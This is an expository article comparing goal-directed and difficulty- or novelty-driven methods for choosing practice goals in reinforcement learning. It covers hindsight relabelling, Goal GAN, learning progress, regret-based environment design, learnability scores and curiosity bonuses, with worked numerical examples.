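# Goal-directed versus difficulty-driven exploration in reinforcement learning

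## Choosing what a reinforcement learning agent practises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which maps states to actions and is now usually a neural network. Training is divided into episodes, each of which starts from an initial state, lasts a limited number of steps, and ends in a reset.

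Someone has to design the reward, and one option is to reward partial progress, such as a robot arm moving a box nearer to its destination. This is laborious to get right. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) cite an earlier brick-stacking robot whose reward had five terms that needed careful weighting. They tried simpler distance-based rewards on three robot-arm tasks, and none of them worked. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push reduced its reward.

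The alternative is a sparse reward, which arrives only when the agent completes the task. It is easy to write and measures what the designer cares about. But an agent that has never completed the task gets the same reward whatever it does, so the learning algorithm has no signal to learn from.

A common way round this is to train the agent on other tasks first. The agent must be goal-conditioned, meaning that its policy takes a goal as a second input and it is rewarded for achieving that goal. The same network can then work on "move the box ten centimetres left" in one episode and "put the box on the shelf" in the next. A practice goal is any goal that the agent receives in a training episode, whether or not the designer cares about it, and the curriculum is the changing distribution of practice goals during training. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues,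 2020) traces the use of curricula in machine learning to a 1985 scheme for balancing a pole on a cart, which began with long, light poles and moved gradually to shorter and heavier ones. A person chose that order, whereas in automatic curriculum learning an algorithm chooses it and adapts it to what the agent can do at the time.

### Two places to explore

An agent must both learn from the data it has and collect data worth learning from. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) calls the second task the exploration problem. The agent must gather experience that improves its knowledge of the world, even when doing so brings no immediate reward. Exploration methods intervene at two points.

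Some exploration methods change what the agent does within an episode by adding a bonus to the reward. A count-based bonus rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely visited. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a bonus of α/√N as a comparison, where N is the number of visits so far and α sets the scale, so the bonus for the hundredth visit to a state is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Curiosity bonuses reward the agent for visiting states that it predicts badly. With either kind, the agent pursues a mixture of task reward and bonus, and Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) note in *DISCOVER* that balancing the two is often complex.

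Other methods leave the reward unchanged and choose which goal the agent pursues. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe the usual loop. Before each episode, a selection rule picks a goal. The agent pursues that goal until it reaches it, then acts at random until the episode ends. The algorithm adds the trajectory to a store of past experience, which it uses to update the networks. The selection rule is the only sophisticated part. It involves its own version of the exploration dilemma, a choice between the final goal and an intermediate one that would extend what the agent can do.

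*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, makes much the same distinction between knowledge-based motivation, which concerns prediction, and competence-based motivation, which concerns mastering goals. A designer can use both. Besides goals, Portelas and colleagues list starting states (begin near the finish and move back), environments and opponents as things a curriculum can vary. But difficulty-driven and goal-directed methods disagree mostly about which goals to practise, because that is where a designer's intentions are easiest to bring in. For example, a designer may want the agent to reach the dungeon, but usually doesn't want it to reach a state just because it is rarely visited.

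### Ways of stating a target

To direct an agent's practice, the designer has to specify which tasks matter and how much. This specification is the target distribution. It comes in three forms, which require different kinds of knowledge.

The simplest thing a designer can specify is a single goal. Diaz-Bone and colleagues give the agent one target and evaluate it only on whether it reaches a state within a set distance of that target. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, require even less, just one observation of the desired final state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The designer needs to know what the final state looks like, but not how to reach it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants one particular molecule. Many existing methods would require the chemist to first list several "easier" molecules for the agent to make. However,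 a single goal carries no information about variants. For example, one picture of the left-hand bin doesn't show that the block must go into either bin.

A designer who cares about a range of tasks can supply example goals. *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) trains a goal-generating network partly on goals drawn from a desired distribution. The designer doesn't need a formula for that distribution, but someone must be able to sample from it without bias, which can require more knowledge of the environment than it seems to. In one of the paper's environments, a small grid world where the agent combines coloured objects, the objects change every episode, and so do the achievable goals. Valid example goals for that world therefore already contain information about what the agent can make in each episode, which is hard to work out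 and which a goal generator would otherwise have to learn.

The most explicit form is a list of tasks with a weight on each. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, write the objective of a curriculum as

J = Σ w(m) · P(m)

where m runs over the tasks, w(m) ≥ 0 is the importance of task m, and P(m) is the agent's performance on it at the end of training, averaged over the luck of the training run. In their experiments P(m) is the success rate, the probability that the agent achieves the goal within an episode. Suppose a designer puts 0.7 on building a furnace and 0.3 on collecting wood, and the trained agent manages them 50% and 90% of the time. Then J = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. Any other task has weight zero. The agent may spend most of its training on zero-weight tasks, but success there adds nothing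 to J except through what it does for the furnace and the wood.

The untrained agent is the same under every curriculum, so maximising J is equivalent to maximising the total weighted improvement over training. We can therefore analyse each decision by how much weighted improvement it brought, immediately or later.

Using weights requires the most input from the designer, who must list the tasks in advance and give each one a test of success and a weight. Pappalardo and colleagues wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a procedurally generated game of gathering, crafting and fighting, and ran experiments both with all the weight on one goal and with equal weights on all of them. Even equal weights can favour some kinds of task over others, depending on how the list is drawn up. If it has forty variants of "collect wood" and one of "reach the dungeon", collecting wood gets forty times as much total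 weight as reaching the dungeon.

Mathematically, the weighted form covers the other two. A single goal is a weight of one on one task, and the task frequencies in a sample of examples estimate the weights. In practice, the designer should pick the form that matches what they know, since inventing weights is no better justified than using none.

### Why not simply practise the target?

When only one task matters, the agent can spend every episode on it, but this works only if the untrained agent succeeds by accident often enough.

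If an agent completes a task with probability one in a million per episode, its first success takes a million episodes on average, and about 37% of training runs will still have had no reward after that many. The task might consist of three successive steps, where an agent that reaches a step has a 1 in 100 chance of completing it by accident. The chance of completing all three in one episode is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. But if each step in turn serves as a practice goal, the agent waits about 100 episodes for its first success at step one, learns that step, waits about 100 for the next, and so on. It achieves all three first successes within about 300 episodes, not counting the time spent learning.

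That figure assumes that the agent performs each learned step perfectly. If it manages each only 90% of the time, the second wait grows to 111 episodes and the third to 123, for a total of about 335, which hardly changes the saving. The time between the first success and a reliable skill matters more. This calculation omits that time, which can easily be longer than the waits for a first success.

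Real tasks can be at least as hard as the invented one. Liu and colleagues ran a uniformly random policy for 600,000 episodes on each of their three robot-arm tasks (putting a block in a bin, a lid on a box and a peg in a hole), and it never succeeded. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result still allows for a true success rate of up to about 1 in 200,000 on each task. In Craftax, Pappalardo and colleagues found that an agent trained only on its target had zero success at the end of training, for all four targets they tried.

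The arithmetic holds only if someone or something knows that the three steps lead to the target, and if what the agent learns on one step carries over to the next. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of the field, describes curricula as relying on transfer learning, in which an agent reuses what it learned on one task when it turns to another. Within a single neural network, some carry-over is almost unavoidable because every update changes the weights that all the tasks share, but it may not help. If an easy step has no bearing on the target, a hundred episodes spent on it are wasted.

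One result from the same robot-arm tasks is an exception to this. After showing that random behaviour makes no progress on them, Liu and colleagues trained an agent that pursued the one hard goal in every episode, with no reward, demonstrations or easier goals. It first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes on the box task, 9,329 on the bin and 15,895 on the peg, and it went on to outperform a version that collected its experience on a human-designed mix of easy, medium and hard goals. The agent learned to move the gripper, then to push the object, then to pick it up.

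Liu and colleagues said they had no clear theory of why this happened. Part of the explanation lies in their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains the networks to judge which future states an action makes likely. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the learned representations act as an implicit reward, which favours exploration before the agent has reached the goal and exploitation afterwards. Also, although the agent pursued only one goal, the updates to its policy used many, and performance dropped when Liu and colleagues restricted the updates to the target goal. The result is therefore evidence against the belief that an agent must always *attempt* easier goals first, but not against the value of learning about other goals. This evidence comes from four tasks and one family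 of algorithms.

### Learning from what happened instead

Hindsight experience replay, or hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, also lets an agent learn about goals it never attempted. It is the easiest remedy to try first because it needs no extra episodes.

In one task from "Hindsight Experience Replay", a robot arm hits a puck so that it slides along a table and stops at a chosen spot. If the goal is spot A and the puck stops at spot B, the episode counts as a failure, with a reward of −1 at every step. But the same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been B, so the algorithm stores the episode twice, once with goal A and the original rewards, and once with goal B and recalculated rewards. The agent learns from the second copy how to send a puck to B. Because the network takes the goal as an input, it can generalise from B to nearby spots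 and eventually to A.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first show the effect on a toy problem. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting string into a random target string. A standard algorithm solved this for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling it solved strings of 50 bits, which have about 10^15 possible states. They argue that novelty bonuses would not help here, because the difficulty is that there are too many states to visit, not that the agent visits too little variety of them.

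Results on the robot arm were similar. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air). With a count-based bonus it made some progress, but only on sliding, even after a search over eleven bonus sizes and four ways of dividing up the space. With relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling worked best when the substitute goals were states from later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes for each original goal. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the training data still carried the original goal.

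They also repeated the experiments with the same goal in every episode to see whether relabelling helps when only one goal matters. It still helped a great deal, but the agent learned faster when the goal varied between episodes. They therefore advised training on several goals even if you care about only one.

Relabelling requires an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn about one goal from actions chosen for another purpose. Relabelling, at least in its plain version, therefore cannot be used with popular on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which Pappalardo and colleagues used in Craftax. It also requires a way to identify, from any state, a goal that the state satisfies, which is trivial when the goal is a position for a box.

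The larger limitation is that relabelling can only reuse outcomes that occurred. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train any policy for the pick-and-place task, and succeeded by starting half of the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. The first attempts probably failed because an arm that never lifts the box produces only episodes that end with the box on the table, and the agent cannot learn about goals in the air by relabelling those episodes. The researchers later found that they did not need the recorded state if they chose better practice goals, with some on the table and some in the air. Racanière and colleagues argue more generally that hindsight replay gets learning started but does not necessarily encourage exploration of the space of goals, and offers no way to generate new ones.

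### Difficulty or direction

Something still has to choose the next goal, and the methods for doing so fall into two families.

Undirected methods choose what to practise based only on the agent's abilities and experience. A difficulty-driven method picks goals by how hard they currently are for the agent, typically avoiding those it always or never achieves, or favouring those on which it is improving quickly. A novelty-driven method picks goals or states that the agent has rarely met or predicts badly. Neither method uses the target distribution, so a designer who doesn't have one can still use them.

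Goal-directed methods, also called targeted methods, choose practice goals to reach competence on the target distribution. The name refers to how practice goals are chosen, not to the agent's motives. These methods must still account for difficulty. Racanière and colleagues warn that steering practice towards the desired goals is usually not enough on its own, because those goals may be out of reach at first. Goal-directed methods add an estimate of relevance, meaning how much practice on a goal will help on the target distribution, and this estimate can be wrong.

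An undirected method relies on the agent acquiring the intended abilities soon enough as it keeps extending what it can do. This is a reasonable expectation in a small world. In the colour-finding room that Racanière and colleagues built, even their untargeted curriculum eventually reached the intended tasks, though much later than the targeted one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues think this approach is unlikely to work for long tasks in large spaces, where the vast majority of goals lead nowhere near the target. Racanière and colleagues also argue that a difficult and novel task may not be useful, giving the example of teaching a self-driving car to do flips.

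## Scoring practice goals by difficulty, progress and novelty

An undirected method gives each candidate goal a score and practises the high-scoring goals more often. Most of the formulas are short, but their inputs are hard to estimate. Measuring the agent's success rate on a goal requires running episodes on that goal, and the rate changes whenever the network does.

Suppose an agent has five possible practice goals, and we know its current and earlier success rates on each.

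| Goal | Success rate earlier | Success rate now (p) | Between 0.1 and 0.9? | Learnability, p(1−p) | Learning progress | Regret, if achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.2 | yes | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | yes | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that accepts any goal of intermediate difficulty accepts B, C and D equally. Learnability is highest for C, which the agent achieves half the time. Learning progress, the recent change in the success rate, is highest for D and zero for C. Regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own, is highest for A if A is achievable and zero if A is impossible, but the agent's record is the same in both cases.

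Goal A may be the one the designer wants. Its learnability and learning progress scores are the same as those of E, which the agent has already mastered. Regret would rank A highest, but in a tie with every other achievable goal that the agent always fails, including useless ones. The scores in the table would be the same whichever of the five goals the designer wanted.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

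*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents Goal GAN, a method for training a single policy to reach any feasible point in a space. The paper measures coverage, the average success rate over all feasible goals. The agent practises goals that it reaches with a success rate between R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.9, because it gets too little reward to learn from harder goals and has little left to learn from easier ones.

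With five goals on a list, the algorithm could simply check each one. When goals are points in a continuous space it has to find points inside the band, and Florensa and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent practises a batch of goals. Two thirds come from the generator network and one third from a store of earlier goals, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
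2. The algorithm computes the fraction of successful attempts at each goal and labels the goal good if that fraction is inside the band.
3. The discriminator network learns to separate the good goals from the rejected ones and from the generator's own proposals.
4. The generator, which turns random numbers into goals, learns to produce goals that the discriminator mistakes for good ones.

A randomly initialised generator would mostly propose goals that the agent cannot reach, so it would have hardly any good labels to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained the generator to imitate the states that the untrained agent visited.

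Labelling needs no extra episodes, because the algorithm reuses the ones from training. But the labels are crude, because most goals get at most four attempts. In practice, a goal counts as good if the agent has both succeeded and failed at it. Florensa and colleagues point out that any R_min below 0.25 and any R_max above 0.75 therefore give basically the same result. Goal B in the table has a success rate of 0.2, so the agent would fail four times in a row 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the algorithm would then reject the goal as too hard. Even so, labelling each goal from three fresh attempts improved learning only slightly. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reimplements Goal GAN with a network that labels goals by predicting success from past outcomes, so attempts at one goal also affect the labels of nearby goals.

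In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to reach any given point in a U-shaped maze and got a reward only within a short distance of it. Over ten runs, Goal GAN covered the maze faster than uniformly sampled goals and two earlier curriculum methods. When the researchers instead rewarded the ant for being close to the goal, it learned to stand still. Training the generator on all attempted goals, regardless of their labels, gave worse results. The generator didn't have to be accurate to be useful, since only about 20% of its goals were inside the difficulty band at any time.

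In a second maze, with several branching paths and a moving point as the agent, coverage in one run rose from 1.4% at the first iteration to 53% at the tenth and 98% at the hundredth. The method also worked fairly well when most goals were impossible. In a six-dimensional space where only about 0.02% of the volume was feasible, an agent given uniformly sampled goals practiced nearly always on impossible ones.

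These results are good for a designer who wants the agent to be able to go anywhere. Coverage weights all feasible points equally, so the experiments don't show how quickly the method would reach a particular one.

### Learning progress

A goal can stay at intermediate difficulty however long the agent practises. For example, if success depends on a coin flip, the agent will always achieve the goal half the time. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to Goal GAN in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* and score goals by learning progress instead.

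The idea comes from developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn somewhat as children do. Baranes and Oudeyer's *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) describes a two-level system. The upper level picks goals based on how the robot's competence at reaching earlier goals has changed, and the lower level picks actions to reach the chosen goals. Their earlier algorithm, RIAC, divides the task space into boxes, compares the newest results in each box with the oldest, and samples from each box in proportion to the difference.

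In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), a "teacher" algorithm chooses tasks for a "student" agent in proportion to the absolute value of the slope of the student's learning curve on each task. The student therefore also practices tasks it is getting worse at, which protects against forgetting. If the success rate on goal D fell from 0.8 to 0.5, D would score 0.3, the same as when the rate rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

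When every learning curve is flat, the teacher samples tasks uniformly, which is harmless at the end of training but wasteful at the start. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports a run with three tasks in which an agent spent 66% of its early practice on two hard unlocking tasks, about what uniform sampling would give, while it still had no reward on the easiest one. By about step 500,000, the agent had learned two of the tasks and was still spending 90% of its practice on them.

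Portelas and colleagues' own algorithm, ALP-GMM, handles tasks that vary continuously, such as walking tracks with obstacles of any height and spacing. After each episode it searches the whole history for the most similar earlier task and computes

absolute learning progress = |r_new − r_old|

where r_new and r_old are the total rewards in the two episodes. It then fits between two and ten Gaussian clusters to the last 250 tasks and their scores, picks a cluster with a high average score, and draws the next task from it. One task in five is random, so that the algorithm can discover progress elsewhere. None of this needs extra episodes, only a lookup and an occasional refit.

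Measuring learning progress by comparing single episodes is risky when rewards are sparse, because the difference between two attempts is mostly luck. On goal C, where the success rate stays at 0.5, two attempts have different outcomes half the time, so the average score is 0.5 even though there has been no progress. On goal D, one attempt at a success rate of 0.5 and another at 0.8 also differ half the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), so C and D get the same average score. In general, two attempts at an unchanged success rate p differ with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the learnability. A designer who uses this method on all-or-nothing tasks is therefore largely measuring learnability.

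Averaging many attempts before taking the difference solves the problem but requires much more practice on each goal. The rise on goal D reaches two standard errors with about 18 attempts at each of the two times. The rise on goal B, from 0.15 to 0.2, requires about 460 at each time. Florensa and colleagues had a milder version of this difficulty when they tried learning progress as the criterion in Goal GAN. It produced very similar learning on the ant tasks but needed more episodes, because they had to measure performance before and after each update.

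Portelas and colleagues used graded rewards, which carry more information per episode. They trained simulated walkers on tracks with stumps and tested them on 50 tracks after 20 million steps. Averaged over 32 runs, walkers trained with ALP-GMM mastered 39.6% of the test tracks, against 18.2% for random practice. When the maximum stump height was raised from 3 to 5, which made many more practice tracks impossible, these averages fell to 34.3% and 12.6%.

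The advantage depended on the walker's body. A four-legged walker mastered nearly every track with random practice, so a curriculum could add little. Most tracks were impossible for a short-legged walker. There, a hand-designed curriculum did best, scoring over 20% against 14.9% for ALP-GMM, because its designers knew where the easy tracks were. The hand-designed curriculum lost on the other two bodies because it ended on the hardest tracks and the agent forgot the easier ones.

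Portelas and colleagues' objective includes a weight for each task, much like the w(m) in J, but they set every weight to 1 in their experiments, and ALP-GMM's rule for choosing tasks doesn't use the weights. The rule also doesn't distinguish progress on a task the agent does badly from equal progress on one it has nearly mastered. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) treats this as a flaw and rescales the rewards so that a gain at a high reward counts for more.

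### Regret

The regret of a policy π on a task θ is

regret = U(π*) − U(π)

where U is the expected return (the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less) and π* is the best possible policy for that task. With a reward of 1 for success and no discount for delay, this is 1 − p for an achievable goal, as in the table. An impossible task has zero regret, because even the best policy fails at it. An algorithm that simply looked for tasks with low scores would fill the curriculum with impossible ones.

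The difficulty is that π* is unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace it with a second learning agent. Their method, PAIRED, varies the whole environment and not only the goal, but the score works the same way. It trains three networks:

- The adversary builds an environment. For a maze, it places the agent, then the destination, then the obstacles one at a time.
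- The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train.
- The antagonist attempts the same mazes as the protagonist.

The protagonist and the antagonist each try every maze several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist solves the maze at least once and the protagonist solves it in one attempt out of four, the estimate is about 0.75. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Since quick solutions earn more than slow ones, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

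If neither agent solves a maze, the estimate is zero, so goal A would score zero until the antagonist happened to find a solution. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the designer trains two extra networks and then discards them.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes it had not trained on, with 50 trials per maze spread over five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth it succeeded in 40% of trials, against 10% for an agent whose adversary minimised its score and 0% for an agent trained on random layouts. On the hardest maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, though they note that training several networks against each other doesn't always converge.

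### Learnability, and what regret estimates measure

Later methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the first agent's own value network, which predicts future reward from the current observation. Prioritised level replay generates random levels (versions of the environment, such as different mazes), scores them, and replays the high-scoring ones. ACCEL does the same and also creates new levels by making small changes to high-scoring ones. These methods commonly use one of two estimates of regret.

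Positive value loss averages, over the steps of an episode, the amount by which the outcome exceeded the value network's prediction, and counts any shortfall as zero. With δ for the error of a single prediction and γ and λ for constants below 1 that discount later errors, it is

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the prediction with the highest return that the agent has ever had on that level:

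MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

where V(oₜ) is the predicted return from the observation at step t, and T is the length of the episode. Both need almost no extra computation.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these scores track regret in JaxNav, where a simulated robot navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They took an agent trained with prioritised level replay and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored highly. An agent trained on levels chosen by these scores therefore spends much of its practice on levels it can already do.

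Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is at fault, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its return well. For example, if the network predicts 0.5 on every level, a level the agent has never solved gets a MaxMC score of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Every level it has solved at least once gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whether its success rate p is 0.2 or 1. With accurate predictions, the solved levels would score roughly 1 − p, the true regret.

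The correlation analysis covers one trained agent in one environment, and "slight" is weaker than the abstract's unqualified claim that the estimates correlate with success rate. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the estimates were at fault. In single-agent JaxNav, the researchers could restrict practice to solvable levels and score each one by 1 − p, which is close to exact regret. An agent trained this way matched their own method. Without the restriction, the same score performed badly because impossible levels received the highest scores.

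Sampling for Learnability scores levels by p(1−p), a formula from an earlier method called ProCuRL (Tzannetos and colleagues, 2023). Here p is the chance that an attempt yields a reward to learn from, and 1−p is how much the agent could still improve. Tzannetos and colleagues showed that, for two simple kinds of learner, choosing the task with the highest p(1−p) maximises the expected improvement at each step.

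With the default settings, the agent attempts 5,000 random levels, and the algorithm stores the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p) in a buffer. For the next 50 updates, half of each batch of 256 levels comes from the buffer and half is random. Then the agent attempts 5,000 new levels.

The drawback is that many attempts only measure p and don't train the agent. This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run thousands of episodes in parallel on graphics processors. In two domains, they also gave their method fewer training updates to keep the computing time comparable. On a physical robot, the measuring would probably take longer than the training.

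They compared the method with random practice and existing regret-based methods in four domains:

- In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success on random levels, and learnability did better on each method's own worst levels.
- In JaxNav with four robots, learnability beat every alternative on both random and hand-designed maps.
- In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods were similar on hand-designed mazes, and learnability did better on the worst cases.
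- In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the task also vary, it beat random practice and prioritised level replay.

So in two of the four domains, the gain was mainly in reliability on hard cases. Rutherford and colleagues also limit the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. This excludes goals like the coin-flip version of goal C, which would have the maximum learnability forever. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1−p), so for graded rewards they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts.

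Researchers have since added learnability to targeted methods. In 2024, Tzannetos and colleagues extended ProCuRL to the case where the designer supplies a target distribution. The extended score depends on both how learnable a task is and how strongly it correlates with learnable tasks from the target distribution.

### Rarely reached states

All the scores so far depend on how well the agent does. Novelty-driven methods can ignore success altogether.

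Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, had a robot whose goals were camera images. They wanted it to practise a wide spread of goals, but nobody can sample uniformly from the valid images of a room, because nearly every random array of pixels shows nothing at all. Their algorithm trains a generative model on the states that the agent has visited. The model gives each state s an estimated density q(s), which is low for rare states. The algorithm then resamples the visited states with weights

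w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0

and trains the next model on the result, from which it draws practice goals. Suppose the door in the room is closed in 90% of the visited states and open in 10%. With α = −1 the resampled data are half closed and half open. With α = −0.5 they are 75% closed and 25% open, which is slower but does less damage if the density estimates are wrong, as they often are for rare states. Under certain assumptions, repeating this leads to a uniform distribution over all the states that the agent can reach.

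The method's main drawback is that it requires a generative model, although the image-based learning method that Pong and colleagues built on already trained one. They call their approach "goal-directed exploration" because the agent pursues goals. But the goals are chosen without using a target distribution, so the method is undirected.

Skew-Fit was the only method tested that made significant progress in a simulated labyrinth. The others included hindsight relabelling, a count-based bonus and an adaptation of Goal GAN that mostly set goals near the start. Florensa and colleagues had reported much better results for Goal GAN in their own ant maze with a different learning algorithm, so the ranking may depend a good deal on the implementation.

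Pong and colleagues also put a physical robot arm in front of a door, with no reward for opening it and no example goals. With Skew-Fit, the arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. Without Skew-Fit, the arm only began to open the door after five hours. Novelty worked well here because the researchers wanted the arm to open the door, and an open door was rare in the early data.

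### Prediction error as a bonus

A curiosity bonus is based on how badly the agent predicts a state. In a common version, a network predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the bonus is the size of its error. The error shrinks as the agent collects similar experience, so it is large in unfamiliar places. It is also large wherever the outcome is random, and practice never reduces it there.

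Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the randomness by changing what the network predicts. They take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the output of f on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus for an observation x is

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same x, so the error comes mostly from a lack of similar training data. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on that other digit fell as the number grew. The bonus therefore behaves roughly like a visit count, even though the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. Computing it takes one pass through a network, plus the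 training of f̂. The algorithm also has to keep rescaling the bonus, because its scale drifts during training.

Burda and colleagues tested the bonus on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and crosses trapped rooms, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with an average human score of 4,753. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for mispredicting the next observation. In Venture, the agent scored 1,859 with the bonus and 0 without one. The bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! no version found any positive reward.

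Some of the gain came from sources other than the formula. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) attached several bonuses to the same agent and found that an older one, based on approximate visit counts, matched the newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge, scoring about 5,000 points. That comparison left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used alongside their bonus and found important. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) has since revised the formula, drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

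Burda and colleagues also ran the agent on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus as its only reward. It consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and found 21 in one run. Its game score rose too, because the agent needs keys to get into new rooms and the game awards points for keys. But the score didn't stay high, because the bonus for picking up the same objects faded with repetition and the agent got no other reward for collecting them.

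## Why difficulty and novelty can miss the intended behaviours

Every undirected method, like the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, depends on an overlap between what is hard or new and what the designer wants. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) looked for this overlap in 48 Atari games by training agents with a curiosity bonus as their only reward. The better of two versions outscored a random player in 75% of the games, although it was never rewarded for points.

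Curiosity did not always lead to higher scores. In Pong, the agent kept the ball in play for longer and longer while its score stopped improving. In some games the curious agent did worse than one that acted at random. Burda and colleagues suggest that the good results came partly from game designers, who lay out games so that finding new things leads to progress. A box-stacking task may not be set up this way, so a robot that seeks novelty may not learn to stack boxes.

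### Many hard goals, few wanted ones

Suppose each goal is a position for a drone in three-dimensional space, and goals get harder with distance from the start. The designer wants the drone to reach one position 20 cells away. An undirected method has no preferred direction, so by the time it reaches the target, it has mastered roughly every nearer position. Those positions fill a ball of radius 20, which contains (4/3)π × 20³, or about 33,500 cells, while a straight path to the target crosses only 20 cells.

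The gap widens quickly with the number of dimensions. The agent masters about 1,260 cells before it reaches the target in two dimensions and about 330 million in six, although the path to the target crosses 20 cells in both cases.

These figures overstate how much practice the agent needs, because it doesn't have to practise in every cell. If practice at one position also teaches the agent every position within two cells, it needs at least 1,000 practice goals to cover the three-dimensional ball (20³/2³) and about five to cover the path. The ratio falls from about 1,700 to 200. It could fall much further with a network that generalises very well, since a drone that has learned to fly left has already learned most of what it needs to fly right.

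The ratio also depends on how many directions are open. An undirected method loses almost nothing in a corridor, where there is only one way to go. The U-shaped maze in which Goal GAN did well is close to a corridor, so results from such mazes are weak evidence about open spaces. A straight path helps only if distance is a good guide to difficulty. If a wall blocks the path, the useful practice goals first lead away from the target, and choosing them requires knowing about the detour.

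Racanière and colleagues make the same argument about complex tasks in general. They say the desired goals probably occupy a small region of the goal space, so expanding difficulty evenly in all directions may be inefficient. This concern doesn't apply if the designer wants the agent to learn all the goals in the expanding region.

### Noise that looks like novelty

Methods that reward prediction error can fail even in a small space if something in it is random. One such method gives the agent a bonus of −log₂ p at each step, where p is the probability its model gave to what happened next. Once the model has learned a corridor perfectly, p is 1 and the bonus is zero. But if pressing a button switches a television to one of 16 equally likely channels, even the best model gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press earns a bonus of 4, no matter how long the agent trains. If the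 designer adds the bonus to the task reward with a weight of 0.01, 25 presses earn as much as reaching a goal with a reward of 1.

Burda and colleagues implemented this thought experiment, known as the noisy-TV problem, in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

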